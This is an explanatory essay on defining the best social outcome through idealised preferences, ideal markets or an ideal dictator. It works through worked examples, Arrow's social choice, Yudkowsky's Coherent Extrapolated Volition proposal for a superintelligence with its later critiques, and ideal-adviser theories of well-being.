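# Defining the Best Outcome by Idealised Preferences, an Ideal Market or an Ideal Dictatorship

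## What does it mean to define the best outcome by an ideal process?

Some proposals in moral philosophy and welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges outcomes by how well off people are, define the best social outcome as whatever an ideal process would produce, rather than by listing the things that make a society good. The process is ideal in that it is free of the usual faults, such as ignorance, deceit and selfish rulers. It may start from the preferences people would have if they knew more and reasoned better, or it may be a market in which every worthwhile deal goes through, or the rule of one person with complete knowledge and power. These definitions can disagree even about small questions.

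Suppose Ada, Bruno and Carla must decide whether a vacant plot becomes a garden or a workshop. Ada, by far the richest, wants the workshop and would pay up to £9,000 for it. Bruno wants the garden and would give it up for £2,000. Carla leans towards the workshop, but she does not know that Ada plans to use solvents there, which would set off Carla's asthma. If she knew, she would want the garden and would need at least £3,000 to give it up.

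The workshop wins a vote based on present preferences by two to one. If we define the best outcome by idealised preferences, we instead count the vote Carla would cast if she knew about the solvents, and the garden wins by two to one.

The outcome of an ideal market depends on who owns what. Suppose the three have equal rights to the plot, which becomes a garden unless they all agree otherwise. Ada, whose plans everyone can now see, can offer Bruno £3,000 and Carla £4,000. This leaves Bruno and Carla each £1,000 better off and Ada £2,000 better off, so the workshop is built. If Ada had owned the plot outright, she would have built the workshop without paying anyone, since the other two would offer her at most about £5,000 not to.

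The best outcome under an ideal dictatorship depends on what the ruler wants. If Ada rules and considers only her own wishes, she builds the workshop and pays no compensation, regardless of who holds the title deeds. An impartial planner is a ruler who weighs everyone's welfare by a fixed rule. Suppose the workshop would add 3 units of welfare for Ada, while the garden would add 2 for Bruno and 3 for Carla. A planner who adds up the units picks the garden, by 5 to 3, and then moves money from Ada to the other two for as long as a pound adds more to their welfare than to hers.

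The market and the planner choose different outcomes because Ada's £9,000 reflects her wealth as well as her wishes. The economist David Friedman explains that economic efficiency measures an outcome's value to a person by the most they would pay for it. A rich person's mild wish can therefore outweigh a poor person's strong one. In *Mankiw 9th Edn Chapter 7*, a commentary on a standard economics textbook, Hill asks whether the world is building the right number of superyachts. It is, if markets work perfectly and the only goal is efficiency under the present distribution of income.

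### Preferences, utility and the Pareto frontier

A person prefers one alternative to another if she would choose it when only those two were on offer. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1950) formalised this idea in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, in a way that most later work shares. He wrote *x R y* for "*x* is preferred or indifferent to *y*" and required a rational person's preferences to meet two conditions. For any two alternatives, *x R y* or *y R x*, so that she can always compare them. And if *x R y* and *y R z*, then *x R z*. Preferences that meet both conditions form an ordering, which is a ranking that allows ties.

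For Arrow, an alternative is a whole social state, meaning a complete description of what each person has, what work each does, where resources go and what public projects exist. So "the garden" is many alternatives, one for each way of dividing the money among Ada, Bruno and Carla.

Utility is a number assigned to each alternative so that preferred alternatives get higher numbers. If only the order matters, then 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 900 represent the same preferences, and the numbers can't show whether Carla's gain exceeds Ada's loss. Arrow worked under that restriction. The planner's sum of 5 against 3 requires the stronger assumption that there is a unit of welfare that means the same for everybody, and whether such a unit exists is an old dispute in the field.

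Arrow also separated a person's tastes, which rank social states by her own consumption, from her values, which add her standards of fairness and other concerns about the world. Bruno may want somewhere to sit, which is a taste, or he may think that every neighbourhood ought to have a garden, which is a value. Markets, on Arrow's account, respond only to tastes. He noted that, formally, nothing distinguishes a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land from his distaste for other people's religion on another continent. Most people would say that only one of these should count in social policy. Arrow replied that this is itself a value judgement, and any definition that uses preferences as inputs has to make that judgement before the process starts.

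An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available change would benefit one person without harming another. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) describes efficiency in this sense as leaving no possibility of bargaining unused. In the example, a garden with no payments is not on the frontier, because all three people prefer the workshop with £7,000 of compensation. The planner's garden can be on it, because once Ada is no richer than the others, she can't afford to pay them enough to accept the workshop.

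The gains from deals that reach the frontier can be very large. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who each value a private good a thousand times as much as a good that everyone shares. Without a deal, they all spend everything on the private good. If they agree to spend everything on the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as one person could buy, which makes each of them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

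Economists agree on the frontier far more readily than on which point along it is best, but Arrow argued that the frontier alone cannot guide policy. In his example, a government taxes a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, it could make everybody better off by abolishing the tax and redistributing some income. But many different redistributions would do this, and society needs a principle for choosing among them before it can make any change. Arrow also saw no reason to consider only changes that harm nobody, unless the status quo has ethical standing of its own.

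The rest of the definition relies on two operations, idealisation and aggregation. Idealisation replaces a person's actual preferences with those she would have under better conditions. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) illustrates the standard motives for it with two examples. A woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would be unhappy, and a man who would love pineapple has no desire for it because he has never tasted any. Aggregation combines several people's preferences into one ranking or choice. In the idealised vote over the plot, idealisation changed Carla's preference to the garden, and aggregation by majority then selected the garden because of her switch.

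### Evidence of the best, or what "best" means

Someone who appeals to an ideal process may be treating its result as evidence of which outcome is best. On that view, something else makes the garden the best choice, and well-informed people are good at detecting it, much as a jury with all the facts is good at detecting guilt. The stronger view is that the garden is best *because* the process would produce it. The process then cannot get the answer wrong, because nothing else determines which choice is best.

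Political philosophers make a similar distinction between fair procedures. If two children share a cake, letting one cut and the other choose reliably produces equal slices, and anyone can check the slices afterwards. Whatever players end up with after a series of fair bets is fair because the betting was fair, so there is no separate way to check the outcome.

Sobel distinguishes the view that desires *track* what is good for a person from the view that they *ground* it. The philosopher David Enoch used this distinction to argue against idealisation. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check that her watch battery is charged, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and improving the watch would be pointless. Enoch concluded that philosophers who say desires ground the good have no good reason to idealise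 them.

Sobel answers with an analogy to tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester might have her cleanse her palate between samples and might vary the order. These precautions give her an accurate idea of her options, and the tester needs no view about which flavour should win. On this account, full information does the same for larger choices.

The reply works well for Carla, who had a false picture of the workshop, but less well for the other ideal conditions. A ban on force and fraud in the market not only improves people's view of the options but also reflects a moral judgement that people should not get their way by threats or lies. The planner's rule of counting everyone equally is a moral judgement too. A definition that contains such judgements can still be informative, but it does not derive the whole of morality from a neutral procedure.

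The description of the ideal process must not already contain the answer. In *Ideal Rulers*, Richard Chappell (2007) asked why people who dream of a perfectly wise dictator stop at one perfect person. A perfect democracy would also make the right decision every time, and in a perfect anarchy everyone would do what they should. Some of his readers replied that a dictator saves the effort of consulting everyone, and that one perfect person is easier to imagine than millions. Chappell answered that anyone who can wish away the ruler's vices can do the same with the inefficiency of voting.

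His argument weakens any definition whose ideal conditions include "chooses rightly". Such a process yields the best outcome under every constitution, so the definition doesn't help anyone identify that outcome. Scott Alexander's *The Invisible Nation* (2014) deliberately includes a condition of this kind by imagining a perfect state that enforces the correct morality. The state could never ban anything harmless, because banning harmless things would be incorrect. Ideal conditions are informative only if they describe knowledge, power, honesty or motives without mentioning the best result.

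Economists have long used an ideal ruler for a more modest purpose. According to Holcombe (2019), the "omniscient benevolent dictator" has served as a benchmark in economic analysis for at least three-quarters of a century. In 1944, for instance, Abba Lerner worked out the conditions for an optimal use of resources and then recommended that government put them into effect. In such work, the economist first writes down a formula for welfare and then asks what would maximise it, so the standard comes from the formula, and the dictator is a convenient way of talking about it.

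### The common form, and three tests

All of these definitions share a structure. People go in, with their preferences, and so does a starting point: what each person owns and which outcomes are feasible. Idealising conditions change the preferences or the setting, and a procedure then yields an outcome. In symbols,

*x\** = *F*(*R*₁\*, …, *Rₙ*\*; *e*, *X*),

where *Rᵢ*\* is person *i*'s ordering after idealisation, *e* is the endowment (what everyone owns before any trade), *X* is the set of feasible outcomes and *F* is the procedure.

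| Definition | Starting point | Idealising conditions | Procedure | Result for the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised preferences | Three voters, two options | Everyone knows the facts and reasons clearly | Majority vote | Garden |
| Ideal market | Equal rights; a garden unless all agree otherwise | Deals are honest, unforced and costless | Voluntary exchange | Workshop; Ada pays £7,000 |
| Ideal dictatorship, Ada's own will | Ownership has no bearing | Full knowledge and power | Ada's ranking | Workshop; Ada pays nothing |
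| Ideal dictatorship, impartial planner | Ownership has no bearing | Full knowledge and power; equal concern | Largest sum of welfare | Garden, and money moves from Ada to the others |

In the secrecy-free versions, everyone also knows everyone else's preferences, resources, plans and commitments. No single text seems to define the best outcome in those words, for either a market or a dictatorship. The definition here combines welfare economics' assumption of open access to information, Alexander's "Economists' Paradise" of complete and honest bargaining, and the argument in the forum essay *The Transparent Society* that people who know more about each other can arrange more trades and trust each other more easily.

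In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek wrote that if we have all the relevant information, a given system of preferences and complete knowledge of the available means, the remaining problem is "purely one of logic", because the assumptions already contain the answer. But Hayek assumes a single system of preferences, and the plot has three, so we have to check case by case whether the assumptions contain an answer.

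Mathematicians call a problem that passes such a check well posed. This means that it has a solution, that it has only one, and that the solution changes little if the data change little. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well posed problem* traces the term to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness* adds that for nearly half a century mathematicians regarded problems that failed as unworthy of study, until Andrey Tikhonov developed a systematic way of solving them from the 1940s on. So when a problem fails the check, there is reason to look for a missing assumption before giving up on it.

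An ideal process may fail to pick out a best outcome even when everyone is fully informed. The workshop is worth £9,000 to Ada and costs the others £5,000, which leaves £4,000 to share. Suppose Ada, Bruno and Carla decide by majority vote how to divide it. A split of £2,000 for Ada, £2,000 for Bruno and nothing for Carla loses to one that gives Ada nothing, Bruno £2,500 and Carla £1,500, because Bruno and Carla both gain. That split loses to one that gives Ada £1,000, Bruno nothing and Carla £3,000, which Ada and Carla prefer. Ada and Bruno would then both vote to return to the first split. Two of the three can always find a division they prefer to the current one, so "whatever an informed majority would choose" describes no outcome. Arrow's paper opens with a cycle of this kind, and his impossibility theorem extends the difficulty far beyond majority voting.

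The market version does not define a unique best outcome. Ada could pay Bruno £3,000 and Carla £4,000, or £2,100 and £3,100, or £4,000 and £4,900. Each deal leaves everybody better off than an unpaid garden would, and each lies on the Pareto frontier. The assumption that people make every mutually beneficial deal rules out the unpaid garden, but it does not determine the payments. That would require a bargaining rule.

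To test stability, we check what happens when the inputs are slightly wrong. Suppose the solvents are mild and an informed Carla would be almost indifferent between the two buildings. A trace more solvent would then change her vote, which would change the building chosen, and Ada would lose something worth £9,000 to her. The planner can face near ties as well, but then either choice scores about the same on the planner's own measure, however much it matters to Ada. So whether a process is stable depends on what one counts as a large change. The test matters in practice because anyone who estimates what people would want under ideal conditions will get some of it wrong.

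### One will or many

Arrow began his 1950 paper by classifying the ways societies make choices. Capitalist democracies mostly use voting for political decisions and the market for economic ones. Elsewhere a single person or a small group may decide, which he called dictatorship, or people may follow convention, a body of traditional rules such as a religious code. In an ideal dictatorship, he observed, "there is but one will involved in choice". An ideal society under convention has only the divine will, or perhaps a common will that everyone is assumed to share. Neither involves a conflict of wills, and both can be consistent in the way one person can be. Voting and markets have to combine many people's tastes, and Arrow asked whether the result can be as consistent.

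If Ada is the dictator and ranks a finite list of options, there is a best option, and it is unique unless options tie for first place. This is why a dictatorship looks so definite compared with the alternatives. But Bruno's and Carla's wishes count only as far as Ada cares about them.

An impartial planner is formally a single will, but the planner's rule still takes many people's wills as inputs. Somebody has to choose the welfare weights, the numbers by which the planner multiplies each person's utility before adding them up. With equal weights, the garden won by 5 to 3. If Ada's welfare counts double, the workshop wins by 6 to 5. The planner could not derive the right weights even from full knowledge of all three people.

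Idealised preferences could belong on either side of Arrow's division. If informed people still disagree, someone must combine their wishes, and the difficulties of voting return. If better information and clearer thought led them to agree, they would have something like Arrow's common will, with little left to combine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for an AI to act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, relies on a good deal of such agreement.

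## What is coherent extrapolated volition?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do if its builders knew how to give it any goal. His answer, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act where those wants agree.

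Yudkowsky began with one person, Fred, who can have one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred wanted the diamond and would have asked for B if he had known where it was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would decide after improvements like this better knowledge. An AI would do this with a model of the person's mind, without changing the actual person.

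Here the improved Fred differs from the real one by a single fact. A Fred who could say what a superintelligence should do would differ much more. He would need years of education, and his conclusions might depend on how those years went. In this respect CEV resembles ideal-adviser theories in ethics, which define a person's good by the wishes of a fully informed version of that person, and it faces many of the same objections.

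### Four improvements

Suppose a town of 100 people must decide whether to close the road through its centre to cars. Forty are in favour, thirty because they want a quieter centre and ten because they want cleaner air. Sixty are against. Thirty-five of them think the shops would lose trade, twenty think people should be free to drive through their own town whatever the effects, and five dislike the councillor who proposed the plan, though they too cite the shops.

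Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they *knew more*. Suppose they learned that the shops would do just as well without cars, and that the fumes would only move to another street. The thirty-five would no longer object to closing the road, and they would enjoy the quiet. The ten who wanted cleaner air would lose their reason to close it, and would oppose the closure because they drive to work. The five with the grudge would find another complaint.

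People would also have *thought faster*, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking more cleverly. In his example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. In the town, someone realises that closing the road only between ten and four would suit the ten commuters.

The next condition is that people were *more the people they wished they were*. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts others. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. It would also find that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of his volition. The five townspeople are a milder case, if they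 believe a grudge is a bad reason to oppose a road scheme. This correction relies on a person's own standards, so someone who was proud of the grudge might keep it.

Finally, people would have *grown up farther together*. Opinions develop through contact with other people, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict how people would develop together, rather than what each would become alone. In the town, it has to estimate how years of conversation would change the residents. The twenty who object on principle might change their minds, or they might persuade their neighbours.

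| After people have… | For closing the road | Against | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (actual opinions) | 40 | 60 | |
| known more | 65 | 35 | 35 stop worrying about trade; 10 give up hope of cleaner air |
| thought faster | 75 | 25 | Part-time closure satisfies the 10 commuters |
| become more the people they wished they were | 80 | 20 | 5 drop a grudge |
| grown up farther together | unclear | unclear | The argument about freedom could go either way |

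The twenty who remain care more about freedom of movement than their neighbours do. They have not misunderstood anything, and facts about shops and fumes give them no reason to change their priorities.

Yudkowsky expected more agreement than present opinions suggest, because many disputes rest on wrong guesses about facts or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also argued that hatreds cancel out, since Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things. Goodwill adds up, because people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well. This is a reason to expect some agreement, though not about everything, and Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing in common.

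People may also agree on general aims while disagreeing about particulars. The forum essay *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* gives the example of a pizza lover who hates seafood and a seafood lover who hates pizza. Both could be happy in a world where everyone eats food they enjoy. Perhaps, at a general enough level, nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as human flourishing. A commenter objected that nobody can carry out an abstract action. Everyone prefers a good world to a bad one, but people who disagree about which worlds are good will still disagree about what to do.

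The essay's author answered with a small model that has six possible states, *a* to *f*. One person ranks the top three *a* > *b* > *c*, and the other ranks them *c* > *b* > *a*. Both place *d*, *e* and *f* far below. Both therefore want *a*, *b* or *c*, and *b* is an obvious compromise, but their agreement only rules out *d*, *e* and *f*. Choosing *b* takes a further rule about compromise, as the commenter pointed out. Similarly, all 100 townspeople might want a town that is both pleasant and free, and they would still have to decide whether to open or close the road.

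### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three measures to describe how far an AI should trust an extrapolated wish. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, an AI may be able to predict only that there is a 30% chance you will want a banana tomorrow. The cause may be real chance, missing information or a calculation too long to carry out. The last row of the table is an example of spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it, but would complain if you didn't.

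*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, as the thirty-five would after seeing the shops' accounts. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that people who want to help a friend should stay at short distances, because they are bad at extrapolating and too ready to interfere with others for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thought an AI could act on wishes at longer distances.

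An AI acts on wishes that cohere, meaning that many people share them strongly, with little muddle or spread and without strong opposition. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so in Yudkowsky's example a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. If each of the 80 townspeople who favour closure cares 1 unit about it and each of the 20 opponents cares 5, the opponents outweigh the supporters by 100 units to 80. That comparison needs a common unit of caring, and Yudkowsky supplied neither one nor a formula for combining preferences, such as the weighted sum of utilities that Harsanyi's theorem supports. He described spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc measures that a better theory would probably replace.

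Yudkowsky also proposed requiring a great deal of agreement to steer humanity towards one specific future, and less to avoid one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant, much wiser selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

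The rule is clear only if everyone agrees on what counts as doing nothing. Closing the road changes the town, so perhaps it needs strong agreement. But someone who sees cars as an intrusion could say that closing it merely prevents that intrusion.

Where the extrapolation doesn't settle a question, the AI should leave people's options open and wait for them to decide, so the town would probably have to choose for itself. If there is too much spread and muddle, a young AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky would allow a small search for another plausible meaning of "want", for instance by extrapolating a little further, but he would not let the programmers force an answer or keep trying definitions until they liked the result.

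### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky argued against the obvious alternative, giving the AI a list of good principles to follow, because he thought nobody could write a complete list. He pictured human values as a sum, *U*(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + …, with hundreds of terms, though he admitted that human minds don't work like this. Ten principles would cover ten terms at best, and an AI that followed them would disregard the rest. For example, it might take away people's liberty to keep them safe.

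A fixed list would also end moral progress. People once regarded slavery as normal, and it now horrifies us. Yudkowsky expected later generations to be just as horrified by something we now do without thinking.

His other reason was fairness. He wrote that the programmers of such an AI are ordinary people with no right to a larger vote than anyone else. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely did not want to ruin the future. He would want them to consider that they might be wrong, however certain they were, and to extrapolate everyone's wishes instead of writing in their own beliefs. He thought they would give him the same advice, so he ought to follow it. If all developers followed it, they would have less to fight over.

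For these reasons he proposed CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure meant mainly to find out what procedure humanity would prefer to it. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or no AI at all. The programmers don't have to get everything right, as long as their first version is good enough to find a better one. This aim also explains why he did not simply have the AI grant each individual's own extrapolated wishes. If the AI started that way, separate individuals would have no way to change the rules that divided them, whereas people acting together could still choose a world of separate individual wishes.

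As a definition of the best outcome, CEV fails the tests for a well-posed problem, as Yudkowsky knew. It may produce no answer. Different starting procedures might lead to different self-consistent results, which he was willing to accept if each was a good place to live. A programmer's small choice could affect the whole future, but he said that a bird singing outside the programmer's window could too. He did not claim that the result would be the best possible. He wanted the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to people, and he wrote that a CEV would have no moral authority.

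He had many doubts, and changed part of the proposal within two days of writing it. He had first included the rules about agreement, such as the one that makes "no" easier than "yes", in the starting procedure. He then worried that they would make the procedure too hard to replace, since people would have to compromise even about whether to keep compromising, so he kept them only as possible rules for a later stage. He also feared that an accurate enough model of a person might itself be a person, and that excluding such models might bias the results. He wrote that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill defined, and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

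### What the later version changes

In 2016 Yudkowsky set out the proposal again in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. In this version, the improved people know everything the AI knows, can consider every argument as fast as the AI can, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Growing up together is no longer a listed condition.

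The entry also connects CEV to a theory of what "right" means. On this theory, someone who asks what is right is asking what she would want if she knew everything, had considered every argument and understood herself perfectly. Her idealised wishes ground what is right rather than merely track it. But CEV is what most people's idealised wishes have in common, so even if it works perfectly, it could produce a result that is wrong by one person's standards.

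By 2016 Yudkowsky no longer thought that anyone should try CEV with their first powerful AI. CEV requires an AI that acts independently on an open-ended task, and phrases such as "know more" are hard to define without making value judgements. He recommended starting with an AI built for limited tasks, whose builders could agree in advance to do CEV next. Two recent proposals avoid depending on CEV. According to *Position* (2026), CEV would require solving the whole extrapolation problem, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint.

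The Arbital entry takes a more relaxed view of incoherence than the original. If people agree that they don't want an AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and not interfere with the toppings. If it finds no agreement even about being killed, the programmers have probably defined "want" badly.

One person's wishes can be incoherent too. Suppose someone choosing a pizza topping prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. Yudkowsky suggests we could give her the topping she would pick from all three, give her the one she would enjoy most, let her choose, or work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences run in a circle. Any of these seems helpful, but they may lead to different toppings.

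### How much agreement is enough?

Suppose an AI could provide a treatment that stops ageing, but acts only when 95% of extrapolated humanity agree. If 6% would still believe after extrapolation that nobody should live beyond a natural span, nobody gets the treatment. A 60% threshold would allow the treatment, but it would also let 60% of humanity enslave the other 40%. Raising the threshold lets a smaller minority block a benefit, but it also shrinks the minority that a majority can harm. The procedure can't be used to choose the threshold, because it needs one before it can produce its first answer.

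A high threshold does less damage if people can still act without the AI. The 6% could stop the AI from providing the treatment, but they could not get it to impose a ban with 94% against them, and scientists could keep looking for a treatment themselves. Some people might still die before scientists found one.

Under a low threshold, minorities would have to rely on the strength of their wishes. In the Arbital entry's example, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. This does not work when the majority gains a lot.

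In 2004, Yudkowsky discussed a harder case, in which 80% of people remain selfish after extrapolation. They might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since this would not hurt the 80%. They might also vote to exclude the other 20% from the procedure. He called this "a real possibility". A correspondent who believed in strong individual rights found it alarming, but Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure. He argued that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from people, and that if he listed ten himself, at least three would be wrong. He guessed that humanity would add such a bill later.

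Yudkowsky was willing to let a "Last Judge" stop the process. The judge might look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. This would be difficult, because real moral progress can look horrifying. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have rejected it because of interracial marriage.

The Arbital entry adds a more elaborate check for the case of a selfish majority. The AI works out the CEV of everyone, and then the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, which can only accept or reject the first result. If the contributors' CEV rejects it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power to. If the contributors' CEV rejects the second result too, the AI shuts down. This gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, which is hard to reconcile with giving programmers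 no special say.

Another approach is to have people's representatives bargain. The Arbital entry borrows a parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. Each delegate can use its limited influence on the issues it cares about most. The delegates bargain as though a lottery would decide the vote, so a group with 1% of the delegates bargains as though it had a 1% chance of getting its way.

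*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) showed that this version gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt other people. In its example, a few fanatics sincerely want heretics to suffer as much as possible. The other delegates fear even a small chance of the worst punishment, so they vote for a lesser one that may still be terrible.

Yudkowsky agreed, and added a note with some numbers. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is then worth

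0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would do better to accept an outcome worth 0, in which the 1% take everything and agree not to hurt anybody. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, perhaps including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. Removing the lottery doesn't solve the problem, because any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, as Cederborg noted.

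Cederborg suggested a different rule, under which the AI would count someone's preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. This excludes the preferences of fanatics who want heretics to suffer. It may not exclude those of people who believe that suffering will save Steve's soul, since they are concerned for his well-being as they understand it. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how the designers define well-being. The rule also works much like a right that the designers write in at the start, which Yudkowsky had refused to do.

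### Whose volition?

Yudkowsky wanted to begin with all the humans now alive and let them decide later whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. On Arbital he gave several reasons for leaving animals out at first. If we would decide on reflection that animals should have a say, our extrapolated volitions will give them one. Including them from the start could be a mistake, and it may be a permanent one. Extrapolated animals might also want something dreadful, such as to rule over other animals.

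As he noticed, these arguments would equally justify including only the programmers. The programmers might be wrong to include everyone else, and if they care about other people, their own volitions will take those people into account. His case for including all of humanity therefore rests on avoiding conflict. Living people can support or oppose the project, and "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, a simple and obvious group to settle on. The dead cannot object to being left out, and the living can include them later.

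A reader replied under the Arbital entry that people could easily argue for including other groups or using other weights. A rich person might propose weighting everyone by their present influence, someone with traditional views might add everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might add future generations. The reader added that if the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal votes would give investors, regulators and AI researchers a reason to fight, because they would lose most of the influence they have now. The disagreement is partly about whether fairness starts from equality or from the influence people already have. Extrapolation cannot settle this, because the AI must know how to weight people before it can combine their wishes.

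Yudkowsky included people who could not cause trouble, such as infants and uncontacted tribes, partly because ignoring living people who lack power seemed unfair and partly because they will live in the future that the AI creates. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) argues that both reasons also apply to animals. He compares CEV to a version that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of an AI company. Few people would risk the latter, even though an idealised chief executive might care about everyone equally. Moret thinks CEV poses a greater risk to animals than these versions would pose to the people they exclude, given how humans treat animals on factory farms. He also worries about digital minds, which might be easy to copy and whose suffering might be hard to detect.

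His alternative extrapolates the volition of every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He responds to the worry about predators' violent wishes by arguing that their potential victims' wishes would count too, and that the desire to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest there is. But he also worries that a small error in an AI that cares about digital minds might lead it to create vast numbers of them and overlook their suffering, and that an attempt to include animals might provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

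Future beings raise a further problem, because the AI's actions affect who will exist. Suppose the AI tries to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts. It could create 8 trillion digital minds that want only to see the number seven. These minds would outnumber the 8 billion living humans by a thousand to one, so the AI could satisfy nearly everyone by displaying sevens.

Moret proposes that at each moment the AI should choose the action that best fulfils the volition of the beings who exist then, and consider no others. New beings are included once they exist. Living people would know that any minds they had the AI create would later have a say, so they would have good reason to refuse to create the trillions of seven-lovers.

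This stops the AI from choosing its own electorate, but existing members could still try to enlarge their share of the votes. A faction could ask for millions of new minds that share its views. Or someone who could copy his own mind could make a trillion copies before the procedure began. If each copy counted as a person, he would hold more than 99% of the votes.

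## Does idealising one person's preferences give a single, authoritative answer?

Idealised preferences can be combined across people only if each person has them. Several philosophers have tried to specify what a person's idealised preferences would be. Their critics reply that the same person could end up with different idealised preferences depending on how she learned the facts, and that she might have no reason to care about any of them.

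Suppose Ines has two job offers, one as the warden of a bird reserve on a small island where a boat calls once a fortnight, and the other running a crowded community centre in a city. She has never lived either kind of life. Which would she want under ideal conditions, and would that settle which is better for her?

### Three sets of ideal conditions

Roderick Firth's 1952 theory is about what is right rather than what is good for a particular person. On this theory, an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them all vividly. He has no stake in the outcome and no special feelings for anyone involved, and he is consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Nothing in this description comes from Ines. If one ideal observer approved only of the island and another only of the city, neither choice would be right.

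In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests a person's own desires by a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings to mind the relevant facts available to the science of her day, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, with nobody praising or threatening her. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it. Suppose Ines dreads solitude because she once spent a miserable week alone as a child. Her dread is irrational if it would fade as she kept reminding herself that the week was untypical. Otherwise, Brandt counts it as rational, however odd it looks to other people.

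David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defined a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, where "we" means the speaker and people with similar dispositions. To value something, for Lewis, is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't desires it without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted as possible, in imagination, with what having the thing would be like. As Sobel notes, this requires an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Ines would need to know how February on the island feels, but she wouldn't need to know the island's geology.

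These definitions can give different results for the same person. Suppose Ines is fully acquainted with both a life with company and a quiet one, and she craves company but wishes she craved quiet. If her craving survived every reminder of the facts, it would be rational by Brandt's test, but by Lewis's test she values quiet.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Critics usually target Peter Railton's version (1986). Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. For Railton, a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of fact or of reasoning about means.

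Railton uses "want" twice because he is asking what the informed self would want *for* the actual person, with all her limitations, rather than for its own life. A fully informed Ines already knows when the boat leaves, so she has no wish to look it up, but the actual Ines should. The informed Ines may also have come to love the mathematics of bird populations, which would be no use to the actual Ines if she can't follow it.

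An adviser may still judge badly. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) raises the possibility that someone who had known the best of everything would see an ordinary life as we might see our own after a severe brain injury, and decide that the ordinary person was better off dead. This judgement would come from the contrast, even if the life was going well.

One reply is that judging everything as a gain or loss from their current position makes people's preferences inconsistent, so any idealisation that makes them consistent must remove this habit. The adviser would then see a good week on the island as the pleasure it is to Ines. This seems right, but it adds a condition that is not in Railton's definition.

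### Trying out every life

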